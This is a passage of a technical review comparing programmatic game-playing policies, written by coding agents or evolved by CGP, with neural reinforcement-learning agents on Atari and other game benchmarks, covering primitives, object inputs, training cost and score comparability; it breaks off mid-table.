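The strongest combination, Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code, came first in six of the twelve games, and no combination came first in the other six. First place means that the program's rating was higher than every human program's, but it doesn't guarantee a win against the human leader. The agents improved their programs against the same pool of opponents used to rank them, so the results don't show how well the programs would do against new opponents.

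Agents took first place in five of the six games with the shortest rules and only one of the six with the longest. Complex rules are a plausible reason, since the agent has to code each rule correctly and work out how the rules interact. But the games with longer rules also had more opponents, an average of 222 programs compared with 98, which makes first place harder to reach. Rule length is also a poor measure of difficulty in general, since by the same count Go has 501 units and chess has 1,551.

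Most of the agents' programs were simple. Across the 84 best programs, if-then rules and hand-weighted scores for comparing moves made up 79 per cent of the decision code, and searches for paths and distances made up another 13 per cent. Only seven programs used more than a tenth of their decision code to simulate future moves.

### Regressions and plateaus

Yang and colleagues followed one agent, GLM-5.3 with Codex, through all 12 games. It reached first place in four. In five others it improved overall, but some of its edits made the program worse. In the other three, Generals, Miracle and LOTA, it improved at first and then plateaued.

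Its run in Dorado shows both how an agent makes progress and how it loses ground. Each player in this game has a base and recruits heroes, who mine gold and fight. The program started at rank 41, and the agent made three main improvements:

- Several heroes at one mine produce no more gold than the best of them would alone. The agent made the program spread its heroes out, stop counting dead ones as miners, and keep track of when each mine was open. The program rose to rank 14.
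- The agent then spent gold on upgrading two main heroes instead of spreading it among all of them. This took the program to rank 3 and added 148 rating points, enough to turn an even match into one that it wins about 70 per cent of the time.
- Near the end of the run, it allowed one hero to counterattack, but only after the enemy had been aggressive for some time. The program finished at rank 2.

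Two other ideas, a team of four heroes and unrestricted use of an ability called Sacrifice, dropped the program to ranks 46 and 43, respectively. Each time, the agent restored its best version before trying something else. The Atari version of Code to Control never restores its best version.

More attempts did little to end the plateaus. Yang and colleagues let the agent continue in four games with three times the original budget. Its rank did not change in Generals and LOTA, but rose from 26th to 19th in Miracle and from 9th to 6th in AntWar2.

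Agents did better with more detailed feedback. In three games, agents that saw detailed replays finished 1st, 9th and 15th, while agents that learned only whether they had won finished 11th, 22nd and 23rd. Playing only the four strongest opponents gave the worst results in all three games, perhaps because an agent learns little from a program that loses every match badly.

Yang and colleagues also suggest that replays of other players' matches can help an agent improve after it plateaus. In Miracle, an agent that studied such replays reached rank 15, while the original run reached rank 26. But an agent using replays of its own matches also reached rank 15 in the feedback experiment, so the difference could be ordinary variation between runs.

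Weng suggests that progress slows because of *coupling complexity*, the number of existing rules, tests and pieces of stored information that an edit affects and has to fit with. An 80-line program in which every line affects every other can be harder to maintain than a 500-line program with separate parts and good tests. If the agent keeps adding patches and never simplifies, the program eventually becomes too tangled for the agent to improve. This explanation is consistent with the regressions in AAArena, but nobody has yet measured coupling complexity or shown that it causes plateaus.

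### Games that keep running while the model thinks

A language model that chooses every action itself also falls behind in fast games, because the game continues while the model is thinking. A coding agent avoids this by thinking between attempts and letting a program play. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on GameWorld, a benchmark of 170 tasks in 34 browser games.

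The coding agent, which used the model Qwen3.8-27B, had up to eight attempts of up to 60 seconds at each task. During an attempt, its program received a screenshot every fifth of a second and chose the next key press or click. Between attempts, the agent could study the recorded frames and test new code on them. It never saw the game's internal state or official score.

For direct play, Qiu and colleagues trained a neural policy with two billion parameters on 395 other browser games. It plans several seconds of actions at a time, so it can keep playing while it computes the next ones. In the results, *progress* means the average distance covered towards each task's goal.

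| | Average progress | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural policy playing directly | 30.9% | 12.7% |
| Program written by the coding agent | 47.8% | 27.8% |

The programs scored higher than the neural policy in all five categories of game, with the largest lead in puzzles (71 per cent against 36) and the smallest in platform games (29 against 23). The comparison favours the programs somewhat, because each coding run counts its best attempt while the neural policy played only one three-minute episode. The two approaches also used different models. When Qwen3.8-27B played 31 of the tasks directly, it averaged 26.5 per cent, while the programs it wrote averaged 32.3. The 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from −1.6 to 13.2 points, so the advantage of writing code is much less certain when the model is the same.

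The programs can be very simple. One that plays the number puzzle 2048 has 153 lines. It recognises each tile from the colour of a small patch near its corner, then moves up or left, whichever merges more tiles. It takes about 5 milliseconds per decision and reached the goal of 1,024 points in 26 seconds.

A run of the game Snake shows how an agent can get stuck on a bad approach. The agent's program estimated the speed of the snake's head in pixels and predicted where it would go. The agent adjusted the safety margins and turn detection, but it collected 0, 0, 2 and 1 apples in its first four attempts. It then looked at another agent's program, which tracked the snake on a grid and planned a path to each apple. Further adjustments to the old program would probably not have led to this approach. The agent switched to it and collected all six apples on the next attempt.

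Even so, teams of four agents that reviewed one another's programs halfway through averaged less progress (59.8 per cent) than the best of four agents working separately with the same total budget (65.2 per cent). Sharing can help an agent that is stuck, but separate agents are more likely to try different approaches.

The neural policy did better than the programs in five games, most clearly in Tetris and World's Hardest Game 2. In 89 of the 170 tasks, including five that could not be scored properly, neither approach reached the goal in any of four runs.

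### Cooperating with unknown partners

In cooperative games, a policy can do well with copies of itself but fail with other partners. For example, two agents that always train together may learn to use a step to the left as a signal to fetch an onion, and a new partner would not understand it. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether coding agents can write policies that avoid this problem.

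Chirra and colleagues tested coding agents on three cooperative games. In Overcooked V2, two cooks prepare dishes together, and often only one can see the recipe. In Yokai, players have to follow what their partner's card movements reveal. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. Each agent had two hours to write a policy for playing with unknown partners, but could test it only with copies of itself. It received no strategies and could not read the simulator's code. They then paired policies from separate runs, with no further calls to the language model.

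The table compares the agent using Claude Fable 5.1 with the neural method that did best with partners from other runs.

| Game | Neural, with copies | Neural, with other runs | Program, with copies | Program, with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, Demo Cook Simple | 170 | 112 | 200 | 196 |
| Overcooked V2, Test-time Wide | 95 | 23 | 231 | 218 |
| Yokai, nine cards | 6.6 | 4.8 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
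| Hanabi | 24.5 | 24.4 | 20.6 | 19.5 |

In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, the programs scored almost as well with partners from other runs as with copies of themselves, and much better than the neural policies. In Overcooked, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that shows it to the other cook, for a small point penalty. One program presses the button when the pot needs a new batch or the partner is adding the wrong ingredient, and it times the press by estimating how fast the partner works. These rules don't depend on a private signal, so they also work with partners from other runs.

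Testing and revising the code was essential. Chirra and colleagues compared the first program each agent submitted with its final one, for three models in ten game settings. In all 30 cases, the final program worked better than the first with partners from other runs. The first submissions beat programs written in a single reply in only eight cases, so access to tools alone was not enough. The model's ability also mattered, as policies from the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna averaged only 4 points with one another in Test-time Wide.

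The exception is Hanabi, where neural policies came close to the maximum of 25 points and the programs fell well short. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that draws the right conclusions from a long history of hints. But programs have an advantage when hints follow conventions that human players have agreed on. Given a written description of one set of conventions, the agent wrote programs that averaged 20.3 points when paired with a bot that follows them. The neural methods, which could not use the description, scored at most 5.6 with the same bot.

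Chirra and colleagues then combined the two approaches. They trained a neural policy through self-play, with an added penalty for departing from the program's choices:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(a_{\text{code}} \mid \tau)\big]$$

Here *a*<sub>code</sub> is the action the program would take, τ is what the player has seen and done so far, and λ, set to 0.2, controls the strength of the penalty. The resulting policy averaged 24.3 points with copies of itself, about as good as the best neural methods. It also averaged 21.7 with the bot, which scores only 21.1 with a copy of itself.

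## What human designers and training data supply

Before any of these searches begins, people decide what the programs can observe, which operations they can use and what form they can take. Some systems also have a teacher to copy. Systems that use a language model start with what the model learned in *pretraining*, its initial training on a very large collection of text and code. The table lists these inputs for six of the systems described so far.

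| System | Observation | Primitives | Program structure | Teacher or demonstrations | Knowledge from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGP, 2018 Atari version | Red, green and blue pixel values | More than 50 mathematical, statistical and list functions | Graph of 40 nodes, one output per action | None | None |
| Tangled program graphs | 1,344 numbers computed from the screen | Eight simple instructions | Teams of bidding programs | None | None |
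| NDPS (car racing) | 29 car sensors and their recent readings | PID controllers and comparisons | If-then choice between controllers | A trained neural driver | None |
| LEAPS (Karel) | Tests for nearby walls and markers | Five robot actions | Loops, conditions and sequences | None | No language model, but its networks train on 35,000 random programs |
| Code to Control (Atari) | Named objects with positions, sizes and velocities | Python, plus functions for looking up objects | Any Python function that returns an action | Written advice but no demonstration | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
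| Heuristic learning (Atari) | The screen or the console's memory | Python and its libraries | Any program without a neural network | Written working procedure but no demonstration | GPT-5.4 |

Code to Control plays 20 episodes per run and CGP plays 10,000, but Code to Control starts with a labelled list of objects and a model that can already program. CGP has to find the objects in the pixels, discover what they do and build a program out of arithmetic.

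### How primitives change a task

A good primitive replaces a long calculation with a single step. The MEAN function averages the screen's 33,600 pixels in one node. Adding them two at a time would take 33,599 additions, and the CGP players have only 40 nodes. But the average is the same wherever the ball is. To find which half of the picture is brighter, a program has to extract both halves, average each and compare the results, which takes five nodes. If designers added a function that returned the ball's height, evolution would probably find a Pong player much sooner, but the designers would have solved part of Pong themselves.

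In Karel, `frontIsClear` is true if no wall blocks the square ahead. Without it, a program would need the robot's position and direction, a rule for finding the next square in each of the four directions, and a way to look up that square on a map. If that took eight symbols, with ten options for each, there would be 100 million combinations to search instead of the ten for a single symbol.

A convenient primitive can also leave out useful information. Trivedi and colleagues found that neural policies trained on only the results of Karel's tests did not always beat policies trained on the whole grid. They suspect the tests are too local for tasks such as Harvester, where a view of the whole map would help.

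Other primitives identify the important objects in advance. *Unveiling the Decision-Making Process in Reinforcement Learning with Genetic Programming* (2024) describes a language for grid games in which programs can test whether a square contains a wall, the goal or nothing, so the search for a program doesn't have to discover that the goal is a special kind of object.

Few of the experiments measure how much the choice of primitives matters. Wilson and colleagues used their full function set for every Atari game and left finding the smallest sufficient set to future work. The clearest result comes from Desnos and colleagues, whose program graphs scored much lower on Frostbite without cosine, logarithm and exponential. These functions have no obvious connection with jumping between blocks of ice, as the game requires, so it may be hard to tell in advance which primitives a game needs.

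Ruling out useless programs can help as much as adding functions. In the combined method of Gumin and colleagues, the coding agent leaves a blank for enumeration to fill and can exclude expressions that make no sense there, such as a condition the program has already tested. Without this option, scores fell in 8 of the 14 games and stayed the same in the other 6.

Their Dodgeball game shows how much of a solution a language can supply. A player earns no reward until it picks up a ball, throws it and hits a moving target. PPO starts with random actions, which almost never do all three, and its final policy averaged 1.9 points. The programs' language has terms for the ball and the target, so even short programs can use both. Enumeration found one that scored at least 12 points in every test episode.

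### From the screen to a list of objects

Code to Control gets its objects from OCAtari, which Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) introduced as an object-level version of the Arcade Learning Environment. OCAtari gives each object's category, position, size and colour. It has two ways of finding objects, and people had to set up both separately for each game.

The first method searches for known colours in known places. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle and the score are the same colour, but the method can tell them apart by position because the paddle is always inside the playing area. It misses objects that are hidden or have flickered out of view.

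The second reads the console's 128 bytes of memory and is about 50 times as fast, but working out what the bytes mean is difficult. Delfosse and colleagues had people and trained agents play while the colour method tracked the objects, then looked for bytes that changed with the objects' positions. They also changed individual bytes and watched what happened on the screen. Often one byte was not enough. Some games store a position as an anchor plus an offset, and others pack an object's type and orientation into the same byte.

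To check the memory reader, they compared its objects with those found by the colour method, counting a match if the centres were within 5 pixels. They report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of reported objects that are correct) and recall *R* (the share of real objects that are reported):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

On seven games, the memory reader averaged 93.9 per cent. SPOC and SPACE, two neural methods that learn to find objects without labels, averaged 77.3 and 31.5 per cent respectively. The gap between the memory reader and SPOC was largest in Tennis, where they scored 99.3 and 40.2, but SPOC was slightly ahead in Ms. Pac-Man.

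The 93.9 per cent figure measures agreement between OCAtari's own two methods, so it would not reveal an object that both miss. Some disagreements are also harmless, because the memory reader tracks flickering objects that the colour method can't detect.

OCAtari lists only fairly small objects that the player can interact with, which is a bigger problem for some games. It leaves out the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, so a program that uses only the object list has to learn where the walls are by running into them.

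### Pixels, objects and memory compared

*A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing* (Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues, 2014) reported the first large comparison of inputs, using evolved neural networks on 61 games. To make the object lists, the researchers played every game, saved pictures of the objects they met and sorted them into classes. During play, the software looked for exact matches to these pictures, so the lists left out objects that were partly hidden and new kinds of object on levels the researchers hadn't reached.

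They compared scores across games with the *z-score*, the number of standard deviations a score is above or below the average for that game. The table gives the mean z-score over all games. NEAT evolves a network's connections and weights directly, while HyperNEAT evolves a small network that generates the weights of a larger one. The other two methods evolve only the weights.

| Method | Objects | Pixels | Random noise |
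|---|---|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.67 | not run | 0.09 |
| HyperNEAT | 0.34 | −0.46 | −0.78 |
| CMA-ES | 0.21 | not run | not run |
| Simple weight evolution | 0.08 | not run | −0.12 |

Every method tested with more than one type of input did best with objects. Only HyperNEAT could use pixels, because the pixel networks had more than 900,000 weights and evolving them directly took too much computation. HyperNEAT's players were not significantly better with pixels than with noise, and with noise they could only memorise a sequence of actions.

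Hausknecht and colleagues interpret the performance gap between objects and noise as a sign that the players learned general concepts about the games, but network size could account for some of it. They put the objects on an 8 by 10 grid and both the pixels and the noise on a 16 by 21 grid, so the object networks usually had fewer weights to evolve.

Object lists make less difference to PPO than to evolved programs. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on eight games using only the positions of the moving objects in the last two frames as input, and it did at least as well as PPO trained on pixels. Deep networks can learn to extract the relevant information from the picture, so they benefit less from a ready-made list.

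Weng's coding agents did worse with console memory as input than with the screen, even though memory contains the machine's whole state. A likely reason is the tangled encodings that Delfosse and colleagues describe. A ball is easy to recognise in a picture, but in memory it may be represented by a number that makes sense only after adding an offset stored elsewhere.

Coding agents can also use privileged information during development and remove it later. *Learning Beyond Gradients* includes a task in VizDoom, a research version of the first-person shooter Doom, in which the player has to pick up a medical kit at the right moment. Codex first wrote a policy that used object information from the game and averaged about 1.01. Its next policy used only the screen and the player's health, and averaged 0.94 over ten episodes, with a low of 0.29. The Breakout player had also switched from reading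 memory to reading images, without losing any points. In both cases, the agent already had a working policy, which made it easier to tell whether a failure came from the detector or the policy.

### How much language models remember

Atari games are decades old, and people have published their rules, strategies and code for playing them. The language-model systems do little to hide the game's identity from the model. Code to Control's prompt gives no rules, but the objects have names such as `ball` and `player`. Weng's instructions ban reading the game's source code but include the game's name, and the model may have learned that code in training.

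Other systems give the model more information about the task. *TextAtari* (2025) has language models choose actions based on a text description of the screen, and even its shortest prompt includes a one-sentence summary of the game and how it ends. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* (2024) has a model write Karel programs from a prompt that describes the map, the goal and the reward.

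A model's recall of facts about a game depends heavily on how much people have written about that game. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tested models on facts about the official games Pokémon Red and Crystal and about Brown and Prism, two similar but less documented games. Every model did far better on the official pair. Famous Atari games such as Pong and Breakout are probably more like the official pair.

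Prior knowledge of a game does not guarantee good play. *FlashAdventure* (2025) asked two models ten questions about specific situations in adventure games. GPT-4o showed signs of having seen the answers to three of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no such signs, but Claude played better. In one case, GPT-4o gave the right action when asked but failed to take it during play.

In the Breakout run in *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Codex similarly seems to have remembered a general strategy but not a finished solution. Its first policy appears from the log to have already aimed the ball to dig a tunnel through the bricks, a well-known strategy that Codex had not yet seen work. The version without the tunnel offset scored far higher. Codex also spent several thousand steps working out which bytes of memory held the positions of the ball and paddle, although OCAtari's published code covers Breakout.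 In the Pong run of Ahmed and colleagues, the model needed seven attempts to write its winning program, so it probably could not recite a finished one either.

One way to test for recall is to disguise a familiar game. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) did this with tic-tac-toe. One version left out the name and replaced X and O with B and W, and others changed the description more. The models played about as well as before, but their written reasoning often identified the game from its rules. Changing names and symbols is therefore not enough to rule out recall.

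New games are a better test because there is no decades-old literature on how to play them. *Memento 3* (2026) presents a system in which a language model writes the rules of a game as code, checks them against what happens and uses them to choose its actions. It cleared every level of the 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which players have to work out unfamiliar rules and goals, and used 44 per cent as many actions as people did. Because these games are public, some material about them could have reached the model's training data. Agents also took first place in half of the student competition games in AAArena, which are much less famous than Atari games, though the agents had the full rules and a human-written program to study.

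In the 14 games of Gumin and colleagues, however, the coding agent scored lower than an enumerator with no pretraining, even though the agent used GPT-5.5, which was pretrained on a great deal of material about programming and games. The agent had to write in an unfamiliar language and could test far fewer programs, so it lacked two of its usual advantages.

The language model's familiarity with the programming language seems to help. *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search* compared asking the model for Karel code, Python, and a combination of the two. The combination produced the most usable programs and the best score.

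These results make it unlikely that coding agents depend on memorised solutions, but they don't show how much recalling training data helps on Atari. An easy first test would be to replace `ball` and `player` with neutral labels. A model might still recognise Pong from the way the objects move, so a better test would also change the rules, for example by making the ball pass through one wall and return from the other.

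### Whether people solved the hard part

Once a program has `ball_y` and `paddle_y`, the Pong policy is three lines long. Critics can therefore argue that these systems do well because people have already done the hard part of turning a picture into a few meaningful numbers and choosing the right operations to apply to them.

An experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how much human knowledge can help a game-playing policy. In the game Stack, the player drops moving blocks to build a tower of up to 30 layers. The best neural policy they trained for a simulated version averaged 4 layers. A program written by hand, using the same pictures and three-second delay, averaged 29.6 layers and completed 14 of 16 towers. Its author knew exactly how the simulator drew the blocks, while the neural policy had to learn this.

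Neural agents depend on design choices too. Kelly and Heywood point out that DQN receives a cropped picture of 84 by 84 pixels and several frames at once, which removes the flicker. This is a fair defense of CGP and program graphs, since both start from the screen and the graphs see only one frame at a time. It is a weaker defense of programs that use OCAtari, because OCAtari needs a new set of rules for each game, while DQN's designers used the same picture size and network for 49 games.

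The fairest comparison gives both kinds of policy the same inputs, as Garnier and colleagues did in their fluid-control experiments. So better inputs can't explain the programs' wins in those experiments, although the coding agent still had the benefit of pretraining.

Another reply is that designers can reuse primitives instead of choosing new ones for every game. CGP used one function set for 61 Atari games, and Gumin and colleagues used one language for all 14 of their games. But Gumin and colleagues designed both the language and the games, so the close fit is not surprising.

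*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) studied reuse by letting a small language model choose between ready-made code skills and basic actions. After reinforcement learning, the share of skills in a typical episode rose from 41 to 78 per cent, mostly through a few simple routines. Across all episodes, though, basic actions still made up about a third of what the model did, almost the same as before training.

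A third reply is that a system can learn its own primitives. DreamCoder, for example, solves a set of tasks, finds pieces of code that recur in the solutions and adds them to its language as new functions. It also trains a neural network to suggest which functions a new task needs. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (2024) tested the two parts separately on ARC, a collection of puzzles with coloured grids. The network doubled the number of puzzles solved, while the learned functions added only a few. The hand-designed language may have left little to learn because it already contained powerful functions.

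Systems that learn libraries of functions also need primitives to start from. *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics* (2021) began with a low-level language so that the system would have to learn more specialised functions itself. But that language included functions for reading the attributes of objects, so people had already divided the scene into objects. Voyager, a system in which a language model plays Minecraft and saves successful programs for later use, reads the game's state through a programming interface instead of from the screen. Learning a library can reduce the work of designing primitives, but none of these systems learned to find objects in a picture.

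The objection applies less to coding agents that write their own detectors. Codex wrote its own for Breakout, and the browser-game programs of Qiu and colleagues worked entirely from screenshots, though both had standard image-processing tools. In their main experiment, Qiu and colleagues also gave the agent a recording of another policy's play. When they repeated 31 tasks with only the first frame instead, average progress was 32.3 per cent in both cases. The recording therefore seems to have added almost nothing, but the agent could still learn from up to eight attempts of its own.

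## Scores, training data and running cost compared with neural agents

Most of the comparisons so far are with DQN or PPO, and newer neural agents score much higher than either. The table shows results for 57 Atari games, collected in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (Clark, Evers and Hare, 2025). All the agents trained on 200 million frames per game with sticky actions, and the scores are from the end of training.

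| Agent | Median human-normalised score | Games above the human reference |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.59 | 19 |
| Rainbow | 1.49 | 40 |
| BTR | 4.20 | 49 |
| BTR + RISE | 6.13 | 50 |
| DreamerV3 | 8.33 | 49 |
| MEME | 8.31 | 51 |

Rainbow combines several improvements to DQN, BTR ("Beyond the Rainbow") adds more, and RISE gives BTR a memory of earlier frames. DreamerV3 learns to predict the game and trains on its own predictions. MEME is a faster successor to Agent57, which in 2020 became the first agent to beat the human reference score on all 57 games.

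The Codex programs in *Learning Beyond Gradients* had a median score of 0.83, which is above DQN's but only a tenth of DreamerV3's or MEME's. They also had a tenth as many frames, but more might not have helped much, because with screen input their median had already reached 0.81 about halfway through the budget. On Breakout, however, Codex scored 864 points without sticky actions, while the best of the six neural agents scored 613.

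Record-setting neural agents still fall short of the best human players. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) scores agents on a scale where random play is 0 and the human world record is 100 per cent. The median is 44 per cent for Agent57 and 65 per cent for LBC, a later agent whose average is more than 100 times the ordinary human reference.

Neural agents also struggle with games that require a long series of correct moves. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, tested the agent Wayfarer on ten of the hardest games. Wayfarer learns reusable skills, such as climbing down a ladder, and chooses among them. After 200 million frames, its median score was 0.69, about the same as DreamerV3's. None of the agents tested scored above zero in Pitfall.

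### The 2018 wins against newer agents

The evolved pixel programs of Wilson and colleagues beat every other agent in their comparison on eight games. The next table compares those scores with the scores of two of the newer agents, with values above 100 rounded to three significant figures.

| Game | CGP, 2018 | BTR + RISE | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender | 993,000 | 487,000 | 580,000 |
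| Solaris | 8,320 | 5,820 | 5,850 |
| Gravitar | 2,350 | 3,900 | 12,600 |
| Asteroids | 9,410 | 65,700 | 349,000 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 57,400 | 125,000 | 155,000 |
| Yars' Revenge | 28,800 | 479,000 | 676,000 |
| James Bond | 6,130 | 52,400 | 24,000 |
| Pong | 20 | 21 | 20 |

Only Defender and Solaris would still be wins, and Solaris is doubtful. When Cofala and colleagues rebuilt the method and tested the programs on new episodes, they scored at most about three-fifths of their recorded scores. Three-fifths of the Solaris score is about 5,000, below both neural agents. The Defender score looks more reliable because it varied by less than 1 per cent across the five runs, which probably all produced programs that score in the same consistent way.

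### Two hours of play

The Atari 100k test measures how well an agent learns from little experience. It allows 100,000 steps of four frames each, or about two hours of play, on 26 games that don't need advanced exploration or memory. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) scored 0.96 with MeanQ-BBF, which averages the predictions of five large networks. A single network of the same kind, BBF, scored 0.84.

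These figures are *interquartile means*. To calculate one, researchers sort the normalised scores from all games and runs, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest. Using a different average can change the score more than using a different agent. In the comparison table of *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), the DIAMOND agent has a mean of 1.46, an interquartile mean of 0.64 and a median of 0.37, so the same results could support a claim that it plays much better or much worse than people. It beat the human reference on 11 of the 26 games.

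Programs written by language models look strongest when play is limited to about 100,000 steps. In Breakout, the five neural agents in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored between 10 and 18 points after 100,000 steps, while Codex's program scored 387 after 43,303. But Codex's program read the ball's position from the console's memory, which made its task easier. Evolved programs don't show the same strength with limited play. In Boxing, the CGP programs scored 38.4 after far more play than the two hours DreamerV3 took to score 82.

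Ahmed and colleagues also gave PPO 100,000 steps, and Code to Control beat it, but PPO is a weak opponent when training is limited. In *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (2026), PPO scored 296 points in Asterix after 10 million frames, compared with 2,699 for Rainbow and 7,319 for DreamerV3. BBF or DreamerV3 would be a harder test for Code to Control.

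### Why published scores are hard to compare

Reporting the best of many episodes can make a poor method look good. Suppose a language model writes 20 policies that are all equally good, and each plays one episode. Every episode is equally likely to score 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 or 600, so the true average is 350. The chance that at least one of the 20 scores 600 is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{20} \approx 0.97$$

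The expected best score is 496 with three episodes, 556 with six and 597 with twenty. Repeating the search three times and taking the median doesn't remove this upward bias, because each of the three scores is already the best of 20. A competing agent that always scores 450 would look worse despite having a higher average.

Code to Control reports scores of this kind, taking the best of 20 episodes and then the median of three runs. The inflation is small if a program's score hardly varies between episodes. If the PPO scores in the same comparison are also best episodes, they are inflated even more, because 20 million steps contain thousands of episodes. The Codex median of 1.18 is inflated in the same way, since it counts only the best run for each game. Lintunen and Machado avoid the problem by averaging every episode in the last tenth of training.

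The amount of play matters even more. These are DreamerV3's scores in Asterix from three different papers:

| Frames of play | DreamerV3 in Asterix |
|---|---|
| 400,000 | 1,062 |
| 10 million | 7,319 |
| 200 million | 441,763 |

The CGP programs scored 1,880 in Asterix after at most 180 million frames. This is higher than DreamerV3's score in the first row and less than 0.5 per cent of its score in the last row. Other settings may differ between the three papers but are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

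Another source of bias is tuning a method on the games used to test it, as Wilson and colleagues did with nine games. *Short-to-Long* (2026) separates development games from test games more clearly. It identifies five games used during development and reports results for each of the 57, so readers can check the other 52 separately.

Errors in the reference scores can also change a result. Wilson and colleagues list a human score of 3,800 in Battle Zone, but the reference table in Lu and colleagues lists 37,187.5. The lower number is probably missing a digit. The CGP programs scored 34,200, so using the higher reference reduces their wins over the human tester from 16 to 15.

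The agents also often play under different conditions, and no conversion factor can correct for the differences. The neural agents in Clark and colleagues' table receive pixels and play with sticky actions. Code to Control receives a list of objects, and the Codex programs played without sticky actions.

### Training cost in hours of play

Papers on evolution report training budgets in evaluations, and papers on neural agents report them in steps or frames, so comparing them requires converting both to frames. For the 2018 CGP programs, 10,000 evaluations of up to 18,000 frames come to at most 180 million frames, close to the 200 million commonly used for DQN. The true figure may be lower because many games end early. But the 18,000 limit excludes the frames on which a sticky action overrode the program, about a quarter of the total, and counting those raises the maximum to about 240 million.

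The next table converts the budgets to hours of play at 60 frames a second, assuming four frames per step where a paper gives its budget in steps.

| Method | Frames per run | Hours of play |
|---|---|---|
| DQN and the newer neural agents | 200 million | 926 |
| CGP, 2018 | up to 180 million | up to 833 |
| PPO, longer run in Ahmed and colleagues | 80 million | 370 |
| Codex on one game | up to 20 million | 93 |
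| Atari 100k test | 400,000 | 1.9 |
| Code to Control in Pong | about 101,000 | 0.5 |

Evolution therefore saved little or no playing time compared with DQN, while Code to Control needed about half an hour of play. That half hour covers only the 25,312 steps up to the episode with the best program, but the system has to play all 20 episodes before it can identify that program. If the remaining episodes were about as long, the whole run took around 72,000 steps, or an hour and twenty minutes of play.

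The frame count also leaves out the computing used by the language model. Code to Control used 120 calls and 487,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for one run on each of six games. Those figures don't include pretraining, which took far more computing than any of these Atari experiments. It is hard to say how much of the pretraining to attribute to a Pong program, because the same model is also used for many other tasks.

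Neural agents can also use more computing in place of more play. MeanQ-BBF needed about eight times as many GPU hours as BBF to get its higher score. BTR + RISE instead uses a lot of play and modest hardware. It gets through 200 million frames, more than five weeks of play, within a day on one high-end desktop PC. An Atari emulator can generate extra frames quickly, so reducing the practice needed matters much more for a robot, which can't practise faster than real time.

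Wilson and colleagues believed that CGP could reach its scores much faster than other methods on similar hardware, because it spends nearly all of its computing time running the games. They left a careful measurement to future work.

### Time per decision

After training, a program takes very little compute to run. Ahmed and colleagues measured the median time each of four kinds of agent took to choose an action over 300 game states.

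| Agent | Time per decision | Compared with Code to Control |
|---|---|---|
| Code to Control program | 11.4 microseconds | 1 |
| PPO network | 76.5 microseconds | 7 times as long |
| WorldCoder, planning with its model of the game | 46 milliseconds | 4,000 times as long |
| Language model choosing each action | 1.29 seconds | 113,000 times as long |

The time for WorldCoder is an average, because one round of planning can supply several actions. The 11.4 microseconds cover only the program, which can't run until other software has found the objects on the screen.

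With a frame skip of four, an Atari agent has 67 milliseconds for each decision. The program and the PPO network both finish well within that limit, so the difference between them doesn't matter in a single game. It can matter when a developer wants to run millions of test steps with little computation, which is why Weng wanted rule-based players. WorldCoder barely meets the 67-millisecond limit and would be too slow for an agent that acts on every frame. The language model takes as long to make one decision as the agent has for 19.

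Choosing every action with a language model also uses far more tokens than having one write a program. In Flappy Bird, where a bird must fly through gaps between pipes, a language model playing directly used 44.5 million tokens and lost after five points. Code to Control used 96,000 tokens to write a program that survived all 20,000 steps of the test. PPO learned to play about as well, but needed 2 million training steps, compared with 21,419 for Code to Control.

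The extra computing doesn't lead to better play on Atari. *AtariBench* (2026) compares models that read both images and text with neural agents trained for each game. In 30-second episodes without sticky actions, the trained agents came first on 14 of 16 games.

### Programs and networks under the same algorithm

Programs and neural policies usually differ in how researchers search for them, so a difference in score may have nothing to do with the form of the policy. Comparing evolved programs with evolved networks removes part of this problem. Wilson and colleagues' results table also includes scores for networks evolved with HyperNEAT. Of the 56 games with scores for both, the programs did better on 25, the networks on 26, and they tied on 5. The two methods used different evolutionary algorithms, but the even split suggests that the weaknesses of the 2018 programs came more from evolution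 than from writing the policy as a program.

*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison, though not on Atari. The agents live in a grid world, where they eat plants, hide in trees and avoid carnivores. Each agent inherits one function that chooses its actions and another that rates its situation. During its life, the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that raised the rating. Agents with enough energy reproduce, and their offspring inherit slightly mutated functions.

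In the neural version, both functions are single-layer networks. In the programmatic version, they are *soft decision lists*, which resemble if-then rules but switch gradually. Each list has two clauses, and each clause has a gate *g* between 0 and 1 that depends on what the agent observes. The second clause applies only as far as the first does not:

$$p_1 = g_1, \qquad p_2 = (1-g_1)\,g_2$$

If the gates are 0.8 and 0.9, the first clause has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.18. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo ran 4,000 trials of each version, with and without learning and evolution. A trial ended when every agent was dead or after 2,000 steps.

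| | Neural, average steps survived | Decision list, average steps survived |
|---|---|---|
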